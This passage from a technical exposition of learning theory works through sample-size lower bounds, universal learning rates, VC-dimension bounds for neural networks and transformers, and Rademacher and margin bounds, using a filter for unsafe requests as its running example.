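The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all labellings. Under a uniform draw, known labels carry no information about unknown ones, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the uniform distribution as an assumption that learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested this assumption by using trained neural networks to compress the labels of data sets. Fewer than 1 in 500,000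 uniformly drawn label sequences can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The networks shortened the labels of most of the tabular data sets, and of two standard image collections, by far more than would be likely under a uniform draw.

Wolpert (2020) answers in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he never proposed the uniform distribution as a description of the world. Showing that the real distribution isn't uniform doesn't establish which algorithm suits it, and neither does VC theory. Sutherland notes that reversing every rule's output wherever some fixed labelling is 1 leaves the VC dimension of H unchanged, even if that labelling is random. Linear filters scrambled this way have d = 21 and the same sample sizes as the ordinary ones, although no one would expect a good request filter among them. The guarantee compares the learner with the best rule in H, so the developer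 has to choose H on other grounds.

Wolpert also concludes that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large sample don't together make a low error on unseen inputs probable. This is consistent with the bounds because the two statements concern different probabilities. Suppose that the labels of 1,391 different requests are coin tosses. The chance that any linear filter fits them all is below 2^(−1233). If one did, it would still get half of the unseen requests wrong. The PAC bound limits how often a perfect fit and a high risk occur together over draws of the sample, while Wolpert asks what to expect once the sample is known. He considers it backwards to average over samples when the developer already has one. However, his own answer needs a prior distribution over targets, and anyone not already certain that the labels are random would stop expecting coin tosses after seeing a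 linear filter fit all 1,391.

### If a perfect rule exists

The no-free-lunch theorem only covers samples of up to half the VC dimension, or 10 requests for the linear filter. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), extends it to larger samples by making most of the hard points rare. The paper takes d shattered points, gives one of them probability 1 − 8ε and divides the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. For the linear filter at ε = 0.05, one request makes up 60% of the traffic and 20 others make up 2% each.

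Most of the sample then consists of copies of the common request. If at least 10 of the rare ones are missing, the learner has to guess their labels, and its average risk is at least 10 × 2% × 1/2, or 10%. Its risk can't exceed 40%, provided it gets the common request right, so the reasoning in step 4 gives a chance of more than 1/7 that the risk is above 5%. With the probability of such a sample worked in, the result for ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100 is

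m ≥ (d − 1)/(32ε).

For the filter, this lower bound is only 12.5. *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) improved the constant in the denominator from 32 to 12, which raises the bound to 33.3.

The confidence requirement leads to a larger number. Blumer and colleagues use just two requests, one with probability 1 − ε and one with probability ε, and two rules that disagree only on the rare one. If the sample contains only the common request, the learner can't tell which rule is correct, and whatever it returns is wrong for one of them. Keeping the probability of such a sample below δ requires

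m ≥ ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ),

which is 87.5 for the developer's settings, so at least 88 examples. The dimension d doesn't appear, so the figure is the same for the cutoff filter on one feature. The formula rounds down slightly. Solving 0.95^m ≤ 0.01 directly gives 90, exactly the number that was enough for the cutoff filter, so there the upper and lower bounds meet. (These figures are for learners that make no random choices. A learner that tosses a coin for the missing label halves its chance of failure, which lowers the 90 to 77.)

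For the linear filter, a direct calculation improves on both formulas. Suppose 20 rare requests each have a probability of just over 1%, one common request has the rest, and coin tosses set the labels. Five wrong labels among the rare requests are enough to miss the 5% target. After 190 examples, about three rare requests on average have not appeared, and the chance that five or more have not appeared and are guessed wrong is about 1.2%. No way of guessing can reduce this chance, so every learner, randomized or not, fails more than 1% of the time on some labelling. The number of examples needed is therefore between 190 and 1,391.

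The 26,960 requests from Blumer and colleagues' upper bound are at least 19 times too many. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues left open whether any learner could match the order of their lower bound for every class, and Hanneke later showed that a learner using a majority vote can.

### If no rule is perfect

In the agnostic setting, the hard distributions use noisy labels. Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. As with comparing two rules by their training errors, finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. At 99% confidence, distinguishing a heads probability of 0.55 from 0.45 takes about 540 tosses, and distinguishing 0.525 from 0.475 takes about 2,160.

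This becomes a learning problem if all the traffic consists of one request that annotators mark unsafe with probability either 0.525 or 0.475. A learner that picks the less common label has a risk 0.05 above the best possible. An agnostic guarantee at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 therefore needs about 2,160 examples for any class in which two rules disagree on some request.

The lower bound grows with the dimension when each of d shattered points has its own biased coin. Each point receives only 1/d of the sample, so identifying most of the biases takes on the order of d/ε² examples. In a version that Sutherland quotes, the excess risk for some distribution is at least √(d/(320m)) with probability at least 1/64. The constant is so small that, for the linear filter, this rules out only samples of up to 26 requests. Together, the two constructions give a lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², which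 ERM attains. The numerical gap between the bounds is much wider than in the realizable case, since the usable upper bound of 232,000 is more than 100 times 2,160.

In the one-request example, the best rule is wrong 47.5% of the time. Devroye and Lugosi held the best rule's risk fixed and found that the lower that risk is, the smaller their lower bound on the excess risk. When the best rule's risk is close to zero, the bound falls like 1/m, as in the realizable case. A developer whose best filter errs on 2% of requests therefore can't conclude from the coin argument that 2,160 examples are necessary.

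### A fixed distribution and a growing sample

A more general objection is that real traffic doesn't consist of one common request and 20 rare ones labelled by coin tosses. Sutherland makes this point about minimax lower bounds, which may have little bearing on the problems people meet. The constructions also change the distribution as the sample grows, while a developer who collects more data usually keeps drawing from the same source.

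In the example with 20 rare requests, guessing the missing labels gives an average risk of about 1.5% after 190 examples and about 4 in a million after 1,000 examples from the same distribution. A worst-case bound falls much more slowly because for 1,000 examples it uses a different distribution, with even rarer requests. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues report a result showing that, for some distribution, the average risk after 1,000 examples is still at least 0.37%.

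Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, developed a theory of learning curves for fixed distributions. They call a class universally learnable at rate r if there is a learner such that, for every realizable distribution D, there are positive constants C and c with

average risk after m examples ≤ C · r(cm) for every m.

The constants may depend on D, whereas a PAC guarantee needs one bound for all distributions. With this change, the average risk for a class of at least three rules can fall at only three rates: exponentially, like 1/m, or arbitrarily slowly. In the last case, for any given rate, every learner has some distribution on which it does worse than that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

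For a finite class, the rate is exponential. Let ε₀ be the smallest non-zero risk of any rule in H under D. The probability that some rule in H with non-zero risk fits all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε₀)^m. If none does, ERM returns a rule with zero risk.

For infinite classes, the rate depends on whether the class has an infinite Littlestone tree. A Littlestone tree starts with one request and branches on its two possible labels. Each branch leads to another request, which branches again, and the labels along every finite path must fit some rule in H. If the class has no infinite tree, the rate is exponential. Cutoffs on whole numbers have none, because once a request with value 7 is labeled unsafe, only the cutoffs from 1 to 7 remain. Cutoffs on the real line have one, because there is always another cutoff between any two, and their rate is 1/m.

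Arbitrarily slow rates occur exactly when the class has an infinite VC–Littlestone tree, in which each step down adds one more request to the set at a node and the tree branches on every labelling of that set. The linear filter's class can't have such a tree, because it shatters no set of 22 requests. The class does contain the real-valued cutoffs, so its rate is 1/m and fixing the distribution doesn't improve the exponent. For some classes, the risk on a fixed distribution can also be about as large as the worst-case bound. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result of Antos and Lugosi that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d where every learner has some distribution on which its average risk is nearly d/(2m) at infinitely many sample sizes.

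Other classes are far easier to learn than PAC theory suggests. For example, suppose the possible requests are divided into groups of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the class contains every rule that flags some subset of a single group. This class has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. But one unsafe example identifies the group and leaves finitely many rules, so the class is universally learnable at an exponential rate. The choice of learner also matters more than in PAC theory. Bousquet and colleagues construct a class with an exponential rate for which some ERM learners are arbitrarily slow.

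*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) removes the assumption of a perfect rule. The same trees determine how fast the excess risk falls. The rate is exponential for finite classes and almost exponential for infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree. For classes like the linear filter, the excess risk falls faster than 1/√m on every fixed distribution, but no specific faster rate holds for all distributions. The improvement is possible because a large enough sample reveals any fixed bias in the coins, while the worst case needs a bias that shrinks as the sample grows. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* shows that, for every class of finite VC dimension, ERM achieves excess risk that falls faster than 1/√m on every fixed distribution.

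A universal rate doesn't tell the developer in advance how many examples are needed, because C and c depend on the unknown D. For example, suppose the classifiers are cutoffs on whole numbers, requests are spread evenly over the values from 1 to 1,000,000, and the correct cutoff is in the middle. The rate is exponential, but at 1,000 examples the average risk is still about 1 in 1,000, much as it would be for a continuous feature. The exponential fall becomes visible only at around a million examples.

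## Computing the capacity of a neural network

The upper and lower bounds on sample size both depend on d, which is exactly 21 for the linear filter. Suppose the developer replaces that filter with a neural network. A network consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. The first layer of units receives the features, later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones, and a single output unit determines whether to flag the request. W is the number of adjustable parameters, which are the weights and biases. From here on, "weights" includes biases.

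The exact VC dimension d of a network is rarely known. Researchers instead bound it by counting the labellings that the network can produce on m requests and comparing that count with the 2^m possible labellings.

### Counting regions of weight space

In the counting argument, we fix the m requests and treat the network's output on each one as a function of the weights. Each setting of the weights is then a point in W-dimensional space.

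For the linear filter, the score of a given request (its total minus the threshold) is a linear function of 21 numbers. The settings that give the request a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane, which divides the space into settings that flag the request and settings that don't. The m requests give m hyperplanes, and all filters in the same region between them label the m requests in the same way. All these hyperplanes pass through the origin, and m such hyperplanes divide a space of n dimensions into at most

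N(m) = 2 [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n − 1)]

regions. For n = 21, N(21) = 2^21, but N(22) = 2^22 − 2, so this count gives the same limit of 21 as Radon's theorem.

A small network with 20 features might have three hidden units and an output unit. All four are threshold units, which output 1 if their total is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. Each hidden unit has 21 weights and the output unit has 4, so W = 67.

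1. Each hidden unit is a linear filter, so it can label the m requests in at most N(m) ways. The three together can do so in at most N(m)³ ways.
2. Once the hidden units' labels are fixed, each request reaches the output unit as one of eight combinations of three zeros and ones. A threshold unit can label these eight combinations in only 104 ways.
3. The network therefore produces at most 104 N(m)³ labellings. At m = 325 this is less than 2^325, so d is at most 324.

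To show that d is at least 40, we place 40 requests so that no hyperplane contains more than 20 of them. The network can then flag any subset of these requests and leave the rest unflagged. If the subset has 20 or fewer requests, some hyperplane passes through all of them and misses the others. Two hidden units can mark the two sides of a thin slab around that hyperplane, and the output unit flags whatever lies inside. If the subset has more than 20, the slab is built around the unflagged requests instead, and the output unit flags whatever lies outside.

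The network's true VC dimension lies between 40 and 324. At the upper bound of 324, the 2023 formula of Aden-Ali and colleagues gives a sample size of about 63,500 requests in the realizable setting, compared with 5,070 for the linear filter.

### Units that pass on real numbers

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2019), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and Pseudodimension Bounds for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved the best known bounds for networks of such units. They illustrate one of their proofs with a toy network that has a single feature x, two ReLUs and no biases, and whose score is

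w₃ max(0, w₁x) + w₄ max(0, w₂x).

For a fixed positive x, the signs of w₁ and w₂ divide the weight space into four parts. The score is 0 when both weights are negative, w₃w₁x when only w₁ is positive, w₄w₂x when only w₂ is positive, and w₃w₁x + w₄w₂x when both are positive. The score is a polynomial in the weights in each part, but it is no longer linear, because the second layer's weights multiply the first layer's.

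In this case we can find d exactly. The sign of the score is the same for all positive x and the same for all negative x, so the network can't shatter three points. It does shatter the points 1 and −1, since with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 the two scores are w₃ and w₄. So d is 2, although the network has four weights.

For larger networks, the argument uses a bound on sign patterns that goes back to Warren. As the weights vary, m polynomials of degree at most k in n variables can produce at most 2(2emk/n)^n combinations of signs, provided m is at least n. Suppose the three hidden units of the 67-weight network are ReLUs instead of threshold units. There are still at most N(m)³ patterns of which hidden units are active on which requests. With this pattern fixed, the score of each request is a polynomial of degree 2 in the 67 weights. The number of labellings is at most

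N(m)³ · 2(4em/67)^67,

which falls below 2^m at m = 888, so d is at most 887. The general formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives a slightly larger limit of 1,044.

### Why depth matters

The table gives the known bounds, up to constant factors, on the VC dimension of networks with W weights, U units and L layers. The last column gives the largest VC dimension that some network is known to reach.

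| Activation function | Upper bound on d | Reached by some network |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | W log W | W log W |
| Piecewise linear, such as ReLU | WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Piecewise polynomial | WL² + WL log W | WL log(W/L) |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)) | W²U² | W² |

Cover, and later Baum and Haussler, proved the upper bound for threshold units, and Maass showed that some networks reach it. Depth doesn't appear in the bound because a threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1. Once one layer's outputs are fixed, the weighted sums in the next layer depend only on that layer's weights. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a unit with w weights can label m inputs in at most (em/w)^w ways. Multiplying this over all units gives at most (emU/W)^W labellings for a network with U units and W weights. The network can produce all 2^m labellings only if m is at most of order W log U, which is no more than W log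 W.

In a ReLU network, the totals in layer i are polynomials of degree i in all the weights of layers 1 to i. A weight in the first layer therefore enters the count again at every later layer. In the 67-weight network, the exponents add up to 67 for threshold units but to 63 + 67 = 130 for ReLUs. In a deep network, the sum is about WL/2 if the weights are spread evenly over the layers, and close to W if most of them are near the output. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that weights near the input seem to raise the VC dimension more than weights near the output.

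Lower bounds show that depth does add capacity, so this is not an artefact of the proof. Koiran and Sontag (1995), in *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, combined threshold units with linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs unchanged. They stored labels in the digits of the weights, as the sine filter does. In their network, n of the weights have n binary digits each, and on input (x, y) the network returns digit x of weight y. The total number of weights is proportional to n, yet the network can produce every labelling of n² inputs. Linear units alone give a VC dimension proportional to W, threshold units alone give W log W, and the two together reach W².

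A network can extract the digits of a binary number such as 0.1011 one at a time. The first digit is 1 if the number is at least one half. Doubling the number and subtracting that digit leaves 0.011, and the next layers repeat the step. Threshold units alone can't do this because they can't pass the remainder to the next layer. A network of ReLUs can, using a steep ramp in place of the threshold.

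Each step takes a few layers, so the number of digits a network can extract depends on its depth. Koiran and Sontag let the depth grow with W, but Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir objected in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (1998) that practical networks often have a small, constant number of layers. The 2019 lower bound also covers constant depth. In one version of the construction, a ReLU network with 83 layers and 1,514 weights stores 1,000 numbers of 16 digits each and shatters 16,000 inputs. Extracting several digits at once adds the factor log(W/L). Bartlett and colleagues also show that this method can't do better, because a piecewise-linear network can't extract the last digit of numbers with more than about L log(W/L) digits. For any realistic depth, their upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor.

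### Sigmoid units

A sigmoid unit applies the smooth function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to its total. This puts the weights inside exponentials, so Warren's bound no longer applies. Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial bounds for VC dimension of sigmoidal and general Pfaffian neural networks*, gave the first polynomial bound, of order W²U². Their method requires a limit on the number of separate pieces in the solution set of a system of equations. Khovanskii proved such a limit for equations that combine polynomials and exponentials, and the logarithm of that limit grows with the square of the number of exponentials. The system has up to W equations with U exponentials each, so it has up to WU exponentials, which gives the bound of order W²U².

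Since U is at most W, the bound is at most of order W⁴. A sigmoid unit behaves like a threshold unit when its weights are very large and almost like a linear unit when they are very small. Koiran and Sontag used this to transfer their construction to sigmoid networks, whose VC dimension can therefore reach order W². Nobody knows where the true order lies between W² and W⁴.

Sharper bounds exist in special cases. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves a bound of order s log s for two-layer networks of s units in which only the biases can change. For a fixed input, each hidden unit's output is then a ratio of polynomials in e^(−b), where b is the unit's bias, so the polynomial argument works again with e^(−b) as the variable. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) reports that two-layer sigmoid networks have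 a dimension of order W, up to logarithmic factors, if the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The exact shape of the curve matters. *A note on sample complexity of learning binary output neural networks* (2010) describes a network by Sontag with two hidden units and infinite VC dimension. Its activation function is a smooth S-shaped curve with a tiny ripple,

1/2 + arctan(x)/π + cos(x)/(100(1 + x²)).

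If the two units have weights w and −w, the arctangents cancel, and the sum of the two outputs exceeds 1 exactly when cos(wx) is positive. The network then works like the sine filter, although its activation function looks much like an ordinary sigmoid. A developer who takes a bound from the table has to check that it covers the activation function in use.

### Real-valued outputs

Suppose the developer wants the network to output the probability that a request is unsafe, and measures the loss as the squared difference between the output and the correct label. The VC dimension is no use here, because if a positive output counts as a flag, a network whose outputs are all positive flags every request and has d = 0, however much its predictions vary.

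For real-valued functions, the usual replacement for the VC dimension is the pseudo-dimension. It is the largest m for which there are m inputs x₁, …, xₘ and m reference levels y₁, …, yₘ such that, for every subset of the inputs, some function f in the class has f(xᵢ) > yᵢ for the inputs in the subset and f(xᵢ) ≤ yᵢ for the rest. Each input can have its own level, but the levels must stay the same for all subsets. A finite pseudo-dimension gives uniform convergence for functions with bounded outputs, just as a finite VC dimension does for binary-valued functions.

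One can compute the pseudo-dimension as a VC dimension by adding the level y as an extra input and having the network flag (x, y) if f(x) − y is positive. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) uses this standard trick to bound the pseudo-dimension of a network by the VC dimension of one with the same depth, one more input and one more weight. The upper bounds in the table therefore carry over almost unchanged. The developer needs the pseudo-dimension instead of the VC dimension only if the loss depends on the size of the output, not just on whether the network flags the request.

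### Transformers

A filter that reads the text of a request instead of 20 features would probably be a transformer, the kind of network used in current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of T tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each as a list of numbers. In each layer, an attention step combines information from other positions into each position, weighted by scores, and an ordinary small network then processes each position separately.

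Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, determined the VC dimension of a simplified version almost exactly. Their transformers use hard attention, in which a position averages the values at the highest-scoring positions and ignores all others. The small networks use ReLUs, there is no layer normalization (a rescaling step that most transformers include), and the numbers that encode each token's position are fixed in advance. The weights can be any real numbers, and arithmetic is exact. With W weights and L layers, the dimension is at most of order

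LW log(TW),

and some transformers reach the order of LW log(TW/L), provided W is at least a constant times L.

The upper bound comes from the same region count. Hard attention depends only on which scores are highest, so fixing the sign of every difference between two scores turns attention into a fixed average, and the output is again a polynomial in the weights. Each attention head (a separate set of scores in a layer) adds about T³ comparisons for every input sequence. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so sequence length contributes just a factor of log T. With a million weights, going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises log(TW) by a third, while doubling the number of layers at the same W doubles the bound.

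The lower-bound construction uses the sequence as a lookup table. Its positions list all possible labellings of about log₂ T inputs, and the digits of a weight determine which position the attention step reads, so one lookup supplies about log₂ T labels. Repeating the lookup in L layers for a number of stored addresses proportional to W gives a lower bound of order LW log T. Yang and colleagues also extend their bounds to transformers that generate text step by step.

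Most transformers use softmax attention instead, which gives every position a weight proportional to the exponential of its score. The exponential brings back the difficulty with sigmoid units. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Khovanskii's theorem to bound the dimension of softmax transformers, including those with layer normalization. For a fixed architecture, the dimension is at most of order T⁴, because attention takes an exponential for each of about T² pairs of positions and the theorem's bound grows with the square of this number. They also found transformers whose dimension grows at least in proportion to T, although their construction lets the position encoding vary along with the weights. The true exponent is unknown, so there is no proof that a longer context raises the dimension of softmax transformers as little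 as it does with hard attention.

The bound also limits what a transformer can compute. Dooley and colleagues consider yes-or-no functions of a sequence that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs. The class of all such functions has a VC dimension of order T⁵, which exceeds the T⁴ bound for long sequences, so no transformer of fixed size can compute all of them.

### Counting bits instead

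Bounds of this kind don't give a sample size unless their constants are explicit. The discretization trick used for the linear filter gives a rough sample size for any architecture. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^16,000,000 settings, so ln|H| is at most about 1.1 × 10^7. At ε = 0.05, the bounds for finite classes then give about 2.2 × 10^8 examples in the realizable setting and 8.9 × 10^9 in the agnostic one.

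Counting weight settings is crude because many settings produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. The count can still give a tighter bound than counting regions. Since d is at most log₂|H|, a network with a million 16-bit weights has a VC dimension of at most 1.6 × 10^7. For a ReLU network of about this size, with 316 features and ten hidden layers of 316 units, the explicit formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives a bound of 1.4 × 10^8, almost nine times as large. Their formula allows weights with unlimited precision, which 16-bit storage rules out.

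Figures like these often exceed the number of training examples for large networks, so they do not explain why those networks perform well. Other bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number.

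## Tightening the bound with margins, covering numbers and Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class. For the linear filter, it is 21 whether the requests vary in all 20 features or only one, and whether the filter separates safe from unsafe requests by a wide gap or a narrow one. A sample size that depends only on d must therefore be large enough for the worst case in both respects. Bounds that account for the data and the gap can be much smaller, and some remain finite when d is infinite.

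### Fitting random signs

Suppose we toss a fair coin for each of the m examples z₁, …, zₘ in a sample S and write down a sign σᵢ, which is 1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F of real-valued functions is

Rad_S(F) = E[ sup (1/m) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ],

where the supremum is over all f in F and the expectation is over the coin tosses. It measures how closely the best function in the class can match random signs, on average.

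For rules that output 1 (flag) or −1 (don't flag), the Rademacher complexity is 0 if the class contains a single rule and 1 if the class shatters the sample. On two requests with different values, the cutoff filter can match three of the four sign patterns exactly, and its best correlation with the fourth is 0, so its complexity is 3/4. On 100 requests, the complexity is about 0.15 if the values are all different and about 0.08 if they are all the same, although the filter's VC dimension d is 1 in every case.

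For such rules, the complexity equals 1 minus twice the lowest training error on random labels, averaged over the labels. A developer could estimate it by replacing the real labels with coin tosses and running ERM.

To get a guarantee, we apply the definition to losses. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and let F contain, for each rule, the function that gives its loss on an example. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

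risk ≤ training risk + 2 Rad_S(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

The last term shrinks to √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) if we use the complexity averaged over samples instead of its value on the actual sample. For a loss of 0 or 1, Rad_S(F) is half the complexity of the rules themselves, which cancels the factor of 2. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let G be the largest amount by which any rule's risk exceeds its training risk. Replacing one example changes G by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity with this property, shows that G exceeds its own average by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ.
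2. To bound the average of G, we replace the risk with the error on a ghost sample and swap pairs at random, as in the proof of uniform convergence. Each swap puts a random sign in front of the difference between two losses. The training losses and the ghost losses each contribute at most one Rademacher complexity, hence the factor of 2.
3. Replacing one example also changes the complexity by at most 1/m, so its value on the actual sample is close to its average. Splitting δ between the two events gives the 3 in the last term.

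Massart's lemma connects this bound to the VC dimension. If the functions in a class produce only N different lists of values on the sample, and the root mean square of each list is at most L, then the complexity is at most L√(2 ln N/m). Rules with outputs of 1 and −1 have L = 1, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits N to (em/d)^d. As Wu, in *Probably Approximately Correct Learning*, shows, the complexity is therefore at most

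√(2d ln(em/d)/m).

If we add one confidence term for the rule ERM returns and one for the best rule, we get exactly the condition behind the earlier agnostic figure of 232,000 requests. Massart's lemma can be loose. For the cutoff filter on 100 different values, it gives a bound of 0.30, twice the true complexity.

### Covering numbers and chaining

Counting labellings treats two filters as different even if they disagree on only one request in a million. With a cover, one filter can represent others that are close to it. A cover at radius r is a finite set of representatives such that every function in the class is within distance r of one of them, where distance is the root mean square difference over the sample. The covering number N(r) is the size of the smallest such set.

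The cutoff filter can label a million requests in 1,000,001 ways, but 10 representative labellings are enough for each of these to agree with at least one of them on at least 95% of the requests. Ten are also enough for 100 requests. Haussler proved in 1995 that a bound independent of the sample size exists for every class of finite VC dimension. If the dimension is d, at most (C/ε)^d representatives are needed for each rule to agree with at least one of them on all but a fraction ε of the sample, where C is a universal constant.

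Applying Massart's lemma to a single cover of radius r bounds the complexity by r + √(2 ln N(r)/m). If r is about √(d/m), then ln N(r) is about d ln(m/d), so the logarithmic factor returns in the second term.

Dudley's chaining method avoids this by using a sequence of covers with radii 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. For each function f, let fᵢ be its representative at radius 2^(−i), starting with f₀ = 0. Then

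f = (f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + (f₃ − f₂) + …

Massart's lemma bounds each bracket separately. The i-th difference has size at most 3 · 2^(−i), and by Haussler's bound, the logarithm of the number of possible differences grows only in proportion to i. The i-th bracket therefore contributes at most about 2^(−i)√(id/m). Finer covers have more representatives, but their corrections are so small that the sum over all i is still a constant times √(d/m). Chaining therefore removes the logarithm from the agnostic sample size.

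### A margin bound for linear rules

The label y is 1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, and we treat the threshold as the weight of an extra feature that is always 1. The margin of a linear filter on a request is y times the score the filter gives it. The margin is positive when the filter is right, and in that case it grows as the score moves away from the threshold. We assume the weight vector w has length at most B and every feature vector x has length at most R.

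For given signs, the weight vector that matches them best points along Σσᵢxᵢ, and its correlation with them is B/m times the length of that sum. When we average the squared length over the signs, the products of different terms cancel and leave Σ|xᵢ|², which is at most mR². The average length is therefore at most R√m, so the complexity of the scores is at most BR/√m, a bound that doesn't involve the number of features.

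To get from scores to errors, we use a loss that is 1 for margins of 0 or less, falls in a straight line to 0 at a chosen margin γ, and stays at 0 beyond it. This loss is never smaller than the ordinary loss of 0 or 1. Its slope is at most 1/γ, so by Talagrand's contraction lemma it multiplies the complexity by at most 1/γ. The result, which IISc's *Margin based generalization bounds* derives in this way, is that with probability at least 1 − δ every such filter satisfies

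risk ≤ (fraction of training requests with margin below γ) + 2BR/(γ√m) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

For BR/γ = 10, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the last two terms are 0.063 and 0.005, which add up to 0.068. If 1% of the training requests have a margin below γ, the filter's risk is at most 7.8%. If none do, about 185,200 training requests lower the bound to the 5% target.

The margin bound requires 185,200 requests, far more than the 1,391 that were enough for an SVM with zero training error on 20 features. But the smaller figure grows with the number of features and passes 185,200 at about 3,200 features, while the margin bound stays the same even for a million features, provided BR/γ is still 10. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't help, because it changes B and the margins by the same factor. The units of the features do matter, because a feature with large values that carries little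 information about safety raises R without widening the margins.

This result is consistent with the lower bounds for linear rules, which grow with the dimension. Those lower bounds use hard distributions on shattered points, where for each labelling some filter fits all the points. With BR/γ = 10, linear filters can fit every labelling with a margin of γ for at most (BR/γ)² = 100 points. On a larger shattered set, there are labellings for which every filter leaves some points with margins below γ, which increases the first term of the bound. According to IISc's notes, the bound holds for every distribution, but whether a wide margin exists depends on the distribution. The developer can check for a wide margin on the training data.

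### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

The bound requires γ to be fixed in advance. If a developer trains the filter, looks at its margins and then picks the γ that gives the smallest bound, that choice also depends on the sample.

The standard correction applies the bound to a list of margins, each half the one before, and divides δ among them. Any γ the developer later chooses lies between two neighbours on the list. The smaller neighbour is at least γ/2, and using it doubles the complexity term, to 4BR/(γ√m). The union bound over the list adds √(ln log₂(2r/γ)/m), where r is the largest margin considered, and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ). With r = BR, the penalty in the example rises from 0.068 to about 0.135.

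Nearly all of this increase comes from the gaps in the list. A developer who writes down ten candidate margins before seeing the data, and later uses one of them, can assign each a failure probability of 0.001. If the chosen margin has BR/γ = 10, the penalty is then only 0.069.

### Support vector machines and boosting

The margin bound helps explain why support vector machines are trained to find a wide margin. When no filter fits the data perfectly, the soft-margin version minimizes |w|² plus a penalty for each training example whose margin is below 1. IISc's notes compare this objective with the bound at γ = 1. The penalties limit the bound's first term, and a short weight vector keeps B small. Because the dimension doesn't appear in the bound, an SVM can also work with a huge number of features derived from the original ones.

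Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first such bounds for SVMs in 1999, with an extra factor of ln²(m). Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, found the exact order. For B = R = 1, let L be the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ. The risk exceeds L by at most a constant times

√(L · (ln(e/L)/(γ²m) + ln(e/δ)/m)) + ln(eγ²m)/(γ²m) + ln(e/δ)/m.

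If L is zero, the square-root term vanishes and the rest of the bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/m. With a margin of 0.1 and a constant of 1, about 11,600 examples would then be enough for the 5% target, instead of 185,200. But the theorem doesn't specify the constant, so this figure is not a guarantee.

The proof builds on *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (2020), which came within a logarithmic factor of the same result. It projects the data onto a random space of dimension 1/γ², up to a logarithmic factor, and rounds the weight vector to a point on a grid. When the margin is wide, few examples change sides of the separating hyperplane, so a union bound over the finite grid is nearly enough.

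This approach goes back to 1998 work on boosting by Robert Schapire and colleagues. Boosting combines many simple rules, such as cutoffs on single features, into a weighted vote. It adds one rule at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. In practice, test error often kept falling even after training error had reached zero, although the VC dimension of such votes grows with the number of rules, which suggests that long training should lead to overfitting.

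Schapire and colleagues explained this by the margin of the vote, which is the weight behind the correct label minus the weight behind the wrong one. A weighted average of rules can't match random signs better than the best rule in it, so voting adds no Rademacher complexity. For votes among cutoffs on 20 features and 100,000 requests, Massart's lemma limits this complexity to 0.017. At a margin of 0.4, the penalty is therefore at most 2 × 0.017/0.4, or about 0.085, however many rules vote. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, used Rademacher complexity to remove a factor of √ln m from Schapire and colleagues' 1998 bound.

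In 1999 Leo Breiman tested the explanation with arc-gv, a boosting algorithm that maximizes the smallest margin on the training data. When the simple rules were decision trees with a fixed number of leaves, arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost, the standard algorithm, but higher test error. Lev Reyzin and Schapire replied in 2006 that arc-gv's trees were deeper and so probably more complex, despite having the same number of leaves. When they repeated the comparison with rules that test a single feature, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins overall and lower test error.

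Breiman's results show that a developer can't rank two classifiers by their smallest margin alone. They don't contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit and depends on the complexity of the simple rules as well as the margins.

### Norm-based bounds for neural networks

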